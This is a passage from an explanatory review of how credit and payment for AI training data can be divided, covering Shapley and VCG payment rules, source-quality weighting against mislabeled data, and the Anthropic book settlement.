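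Equal credit generally pays too little for original reporting because it splits the credit for each item among all the publishers that carried it. An average of 35.1 publishers carried each cited news fact, compared with 5.6 for each comment, so an outlet earns much more from an opinion nobody repeats than from a discovery that many others report. Earliest credit avoids this but pays nothing to over a third of the publishers whose material the answers used, so they would have little reason to join.

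Earliest credit also needs reliable dates. Only a third of the premium publishers' pages had an exact publication time. One specialised site rose from 95th place under equal credit to 4th under earliest credit, probably because its recorded times sorted ahead of others. Even perfect timestamps would only identify the first site to publish a story, which may not be the one that found it.

Marginal credit is also fragile because it depends on software recognising when two sentences state the same fact. Publishers that were the only source of some cited fact collected 66% of the money, and if the software misses a match, it wrongly counts both publishers as sole sources. Mobius and colleagues treat marginal credit as an extreme case, not a serious candidate.

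The choice of rule hardly mattered among the articles retrieved for each query, where 86% of cited facts seemed to have a single source and all the rules gave premium publishers the same share to within about a percentage point. Across the whole collection, only 27% had a single source. A consortium therefore can't really choose between these ideas of what contributors deserve if it can't see who else holds the same data.

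*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) takes a different shortcut to credit artists and other contributors whose work trained an image generator. It scores each coalition without retraining, by generating images with the finished model using only the prompts associated with that coalition. It then fits a set of decision trees to the scores and calculates Shapley values from the trees. It values each contributor's collection as a whole, because adding up scores for single images often underestimates a collection's influence.

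The shortcut assumes that a model trained only on the coalition's work would draw an image for each prompt about as well as the finished model does. Suppose an artist contributed ten pictures, and the model imitates them well only because it learned the style from thousands of similar pictures by other people. A coalition containing only that artist still gets the full score, so the artist receives some credit that belongs to the others.

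### Payments that draw out true costs

A fair way to divide credit may still be a bad way to set payments. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) considers sellers who know what it costs them to share data, in work or lost privacy, and a buyer who doesn't. The buyer asks for their costs and then chooses how much to buy from each. Paying by Shapley or leave-one-out value gives sellers a reason to lie about their costs.

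For example, a buyer might value a first batch of scans at \$500, a second at \$400 and further batches at nothing. Hospital J can supply two batches at a true cost of \$100 each, and hospital L can supply one at a true cost of \$150. The buyer picks the combination of batches with the highest value after subtracting reported costs.

| | J reports \$100 | J reports \$200 |
|---|---|---|
| Batches bought from J and L | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
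| J's profit if paid by leave-one-out | \$200 | \$300 |
| J's profit if paid by Shapley value | \$450 | \$550 |
| J's profit under a truthful rule | \$350 | \$300 |

If J exaggerates, the buyer still gets two batches worth \$900, so J's value doesn't change. But L now does half the work, at a higher cost. J saves \$100, and the group as a whole wastes \$50.

The truthful rule in the last row is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, a standard tool of auction theory. It pays J the buyer's value minus the other sellers' costs, less what that figure would have been without J. If J is honest, the payment is \$900 minus \$350, or \$550. If J exaggerates, L's cost of \$150 comes out of J's payment, which falls to \$400. J therefore bears the cost of shifting work to L and has no reason to do it.

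Fan and colleagues also adapt a payment rule by the economist Roger Myerson:

$$p_j=\hat c_j\,f_j(\hat c_j)+\int_{\hat c_j}^{\infty} f_j(u)\,du$$

Here $\hat c_j$ is the seller's reported cost and $f_j(u)$ is the amount the buyer would take at a reported cost of $u$. J would sell two batches at any report below \$150 and one at any report from \$150 to \$400. The payment is \$200 for the reported costs, plus \$100 and \$250 from the integral, again totaling \$550. Fan and colleagues prove that no truthful rule that covers sellers' costs can pay less than Myerson's. The VCG payment is the same if the buyer can choose amounts freely, but may be higher if, for example, the sellers' shares of a training set must add up to 100%.

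They illustrate the problem with a simulated market in which one buyer estimates an average using data from three sellers. A seller whose true cost is 5 gains by overstating it, whether paid by Shapley value or by leave-one-out. Under Shapley value, the seller's best report is 8, which makes the outcome about 8% less efficient. For leave-one-out, they give the best report as 9 but use a report of 6 to calculate the efficiency loss of 2%. The loss grows as the report moves away from the true cost, so 6 is probably the right figure.

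Truthful rules can make buyers pay more than the data is worth. Suppose scans and diagnoses are worthless apart and worth \$900 together, and each costs its owner \$100. The VCG payment is \$800 to each owner, so the buyer would pay \$1,600 in total. Fan and colleagues can guarantee that buyers don't lose money only when data has diminishing returns. They also prove that if the buyers' valuations are private as well, no rule can at once keep everyone honest, leave everyone at least as well off, avoid a deficit and always produce the best trades.

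These rules also don't match most people's idea of fair credit. If sharing data costs nothing, the VCG payment equals the leave-one-out value, so A and B would again get nothing for their identical data.

The objection matters most when a buyer is still deciding what to buy. If the data already exists and the contributors share a fixed pot, nobody asks about their costs, so they can't misreport them. The pot may still be too small for some of them. A hospital that spends \$350 preparing its records will not join for \$300, even if the division is fair.

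### Paying enough to keep sellers

In *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about basing prices on data values. Their first version appeared before the paper by Fan and colleagues. Unlike Fan and colleagues, they assume that everyone in the market can see estimates of what each data set is worth to each buyer. Sellers set their own prices. The most a buyer will pay is roughly the smaller of the data's value and the buyer's remaining budget, and a seller's best price is always the most that some buyer will pay.

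A buyer with bargaining power could pay less than the fair price, but underpaid sellers may leave. Suppose a data set is worth 2 to the buyer in each period, and the buyer values each period 5% less than the one before. The budget is 1, so the fair price is 1, and the chance that the seller stays after each sale equals the fraction of the fair price it receives. Paying the full price is then worth 20 to the buyer in the long run. Paying 0.9 is worth only 7.6, because the seller has a one in ten chance of leaving after every sale.

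In simulations with two buyers and ten sellers over 100 periods, low fixed prices helped buyers at first, then drove most sellers out. The buyer with the larger budget did best under fairshare prices, while the buyer with the smaller budget did worse in the early periods and gained only later.

Much of this result follows from assuming that sellers react strongly to small underpayments and that the buyer's budget is too small to pay what the data is worth to it. If the budget were 3 instead of 1, the fair price would rise to 2, the data's full value. The buyer would then gain nothing from any purchase and have no reason to keep the seller.

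The model gives a good reason not to underpay people whose data a buyer will need again. It doesn't resolve the problem Fan and colleagues describe, because it assumes there is no private information, which is the cause of that problem. The simulations also estimated value from gradients or word overlap rather than with Shapley values.

### Weighting contributors by source quality

Zahn and colleagues want payment to depend on who supplied the data as well as on what it does. They give each training sample a weight

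$$w_i=q_i\times v_i\times r_i\times T_i$$

in which every factor lies between 0 and 1:

- $q_i$ measures how well the sample's gradient agrees with others. As in Krum, the defence they use for comparison, it depends on the squared distances to the nearest other gradients, and smaller distances give higher scores.
- $v_i$ is for verification. Data that an independent party has reproduced gets 0.90 to 0.95, and retracted data 0.05 to 0.10.
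- $r_i$ is the contributor's reputation, from 0.1 for a history of bad data to 0.95 for a leading expert.
- $T_i$ is the discount for age.

The main test used the wine data with 30% of the labels wrong, and trained a small neural network on the 70% of samples with the highest weights. Over 100 trials, the error was 26.0% with no defence, 12.4% with Krum, 7.6% after adding verification and 4.6% after also adding reputation. Adding the age discount raised the error to 5.5%, because the wines had no meaningful dates.

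These are large improvements, but Zahn and colleagues simulated all the verification and reputation scores. They drew high scores for most good samples and low scores for most bad ones, with some overlap. The test therefore shows how much accurate source information could help, but not whether peer review or a hospital's reputation is accurate enough.

Multiplying the factors works badly when some of them are unreliable. If a clerk records a verification score of 0.2 instead of 0.8, the sample loses three quarters of its weight, however good its other scores are. When the verification and reputation scores were random, the multiplied weights had an 85% higher error than Krum. The weights began to help only when the scores' correlation with the data's true quality reached about 0.5. Zahn and colleagues assume that this correlation is 0.6 to 0.8 for scientific credentials.

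They propose two alternatives. The softmax blend turns the gradient scores into positive weights that add up to 1, does the same for the product of verification and reputation, and averages the two sets. An error in one score can then do only limited damage. The two-stage method decides whether to use the source scores at all:

1. If the product of verification and reputation is above 0.35 for every sample, it assumes the data is clean and weights all samples equally.
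2. Otherwise, it checks the correlation between that product and the gradient scores. Above 0.3 it uses the softmax blend, and at or below 0.3 it falls back on Krum alone.

The table gives the reduction in error compared with Krum.

| Correlation of source scores with quality | Multiplied | Two-stage | Softmax blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −79% | 0% | −5% |
| 0.3 | −31% | 0% | +8% |
| 0.5 | +6% | +14% | +25% |
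| 0.7 | +40% | +35% | +45% |
| 1 | +80% | +80% | +80% |

The threshold of 0.5 therefore applies to multiplication. The softmax blend already helped a little at 0.3.

Faked credentials are a bigger problem. In another test on the wine data, the softmax blend had an error of 2.2% when attackers had low scores. When they faked high scores, its error rose to 20.5%, compared with 9.3% for Krum. The two-stage method detected that the source scores no longer matched the gradients and fell back on Krum, so its error was also 9.3%. The fallback prevents the damage, but honest contributors' credentials then stop helping too.

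Zahn and colleagues say that this method never does worse than the best available baseline, but its fallback guarantees only that it matches Krum. Krum can be worse than no defence. On 20,000 forest-cover records, its error was 34.1%, compared with 29.3% for equal weights.

### Source quality as a basis for payment

Zahn and colleagues suggest that contributors could be paid in proportion to these weights. In one experiment, legitimate novices averaged about 0.5 for verification and 0.4 for reputation, while experts averaged about 0.88 for both. If the scores were multiplied and gradient scores were equal, an expert's sample would earn nearly four times as much as a novice's. The softmax blend, chosen to improve training, would reduce that to less than 1.8 times as much.

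Novices fared better in the experiment itself, because the new method was used only to choose training data. It kept all of the experts' samples and 78% of the novices', slightly more than the 75% Krum kept. To protect newcomers, Zahn and colleagues recommend a minimum reputation score of 0.4 for a contributor's first ten contributions. That minimum is low, since the novices already averaged 0.4. The experiment didn't include the rule.

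A more basic problem is that the weights don't measure what anyone's data adds to the model. Zahn and colleagues write that $w_i$ is "not a marginal contribution in the Shapley sense" and suggest using it as a multiplier for Shapley values. If two experts, A and B, and a novice, C, each have a Shapley value of 10, multiplying by the weights and scaling the results back up to a total of 30 gives A and B 13.3 each and C 3.4. C loses two thirds of its credit, although its data helps as much as theirs and nobody else can supply it.

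If C's data were poor, its Shapley value on clean validation cases would already be lower, so applying the multiplier would penalize C twice for the same fault. Using source scores is easier to justify where the validation cases can't reveal the harm, as with backdoors. Even then, the scores seem more suitable for deciding whose data to inspect, or how long to hold back a payment, than for setting the amount. A newcomer would wait longer to be paid but receive the same amount for the same contribution.

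### Crediting only updates that members accept

Some contributors care about how the model uses their data. In *Towards Value-Constrained Credit Assignment in Fully Delegated AI Cooperatives*, Yoon and Lim (2026) imagine a cooperative in which software agents train a shared model on their members' behalf. One member might forbid military use, and another might forbid scoring people for insurance. In their paper, "values" means these ethical limits, not Shapley values.

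Each agent calculates an update from its member's data and removes whatever the member would not accept. The cooperative then measures how much the remaining update alone would lower the validation loss, and adds up these gains over many steps. If $C_i$ is member $i$'s total, the member's share of the revenue is

$$r_i=\frac{C_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j C_j^{\alpha}},\qquad \alpha\ge 1$$

With $\alpha=1$, payment is proportional to the total, and a higher $\alpha$ increases the differences. Yoon and Lim say that the rule rewards only updates that members accept and that improve the model, but their formula doesn't guarantee this when totals are negative. With $\alpha=2$, totals of 12, 8 and −5 become 144, 64 and 25, so the harmful member would receive 11% of the revenue. The cooperative would have to replace negative totals with zero before applying the formula.

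The measure also tests each update on its own, so two members with identical data each get full credit for the same improvement. With A, B and C, it would resemble paying for 20, 20 and 10 points, scaled down to fit the revenue, so C would get a fifth of the money instead of a third.

Filtering before measuring makes sense, because nobody should earn money from an update they rejected. But the filter is hard to build. An update that helps a model recognise vehicles could serve a delivery company or an army, and nobody can tell which from its gradient. Yoon and Lim list several possible kinds of filter, but their paper has no experiments. A member who objects to military use probably also needs a contract that restricts who can buy the finished model.

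### How existing schemes divide the money

The largest recent payment to owners of training data did not use any measure of how much each work contributed. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement in which the AI company Anthropic pays \$1.5 billion for using pirated books (Associated Press, *Judge approves a \$1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books used to train*, 2026). The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about \$3,000 each, and owners have filed claims for 91% of them.

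The payment compensates owners for piracy and doesn't measure what the model learned from their books. An earlier ruling in the case found that training on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites.

The money goes out in instalments. The first was \$2,203.56 per book, about 70% of the total, according to *Anthropic's \$1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026). Authors who published their own books keep everything, while the default for traditionally published books is an equal split between author and publisher. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, books with disputed splits are paid in a later round, and a court-appointed special master can settle disagreements.

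A flat payment needs only a list of books and their owners. Nobody has to choose a utility function, so no owner can gain by arguing for a different metric. But a flat payment gives the same amount for a book that taught the model a great deal as for one that added nothing. This may matter little for single books, since Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues found that rankings of individual blocks of text hardly carried over from one training run to another. A flat payment would be harder to justify for a few hospitals whose contributions differ clearly and consistently.

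Other schemes charge for access or use. Mobius and colleagues describe systems from Cloudflare and Amazon that let publishers set a price for AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a marketplace that would pay publishers for "delivered value", but had not settled how to calculate it. The company ProRata analyses the text of an AI system's answers and assigns each source a fraction of the credit.

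With a price per visit, publishers know what they will earn before they hand anything over. In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance object that paying by Shapley value makes owners submit their data before they learn its price. A consortium can reduce the risk by guaranteeing each contributor a minimum fee in advance and using the values to divide only the remaining money.
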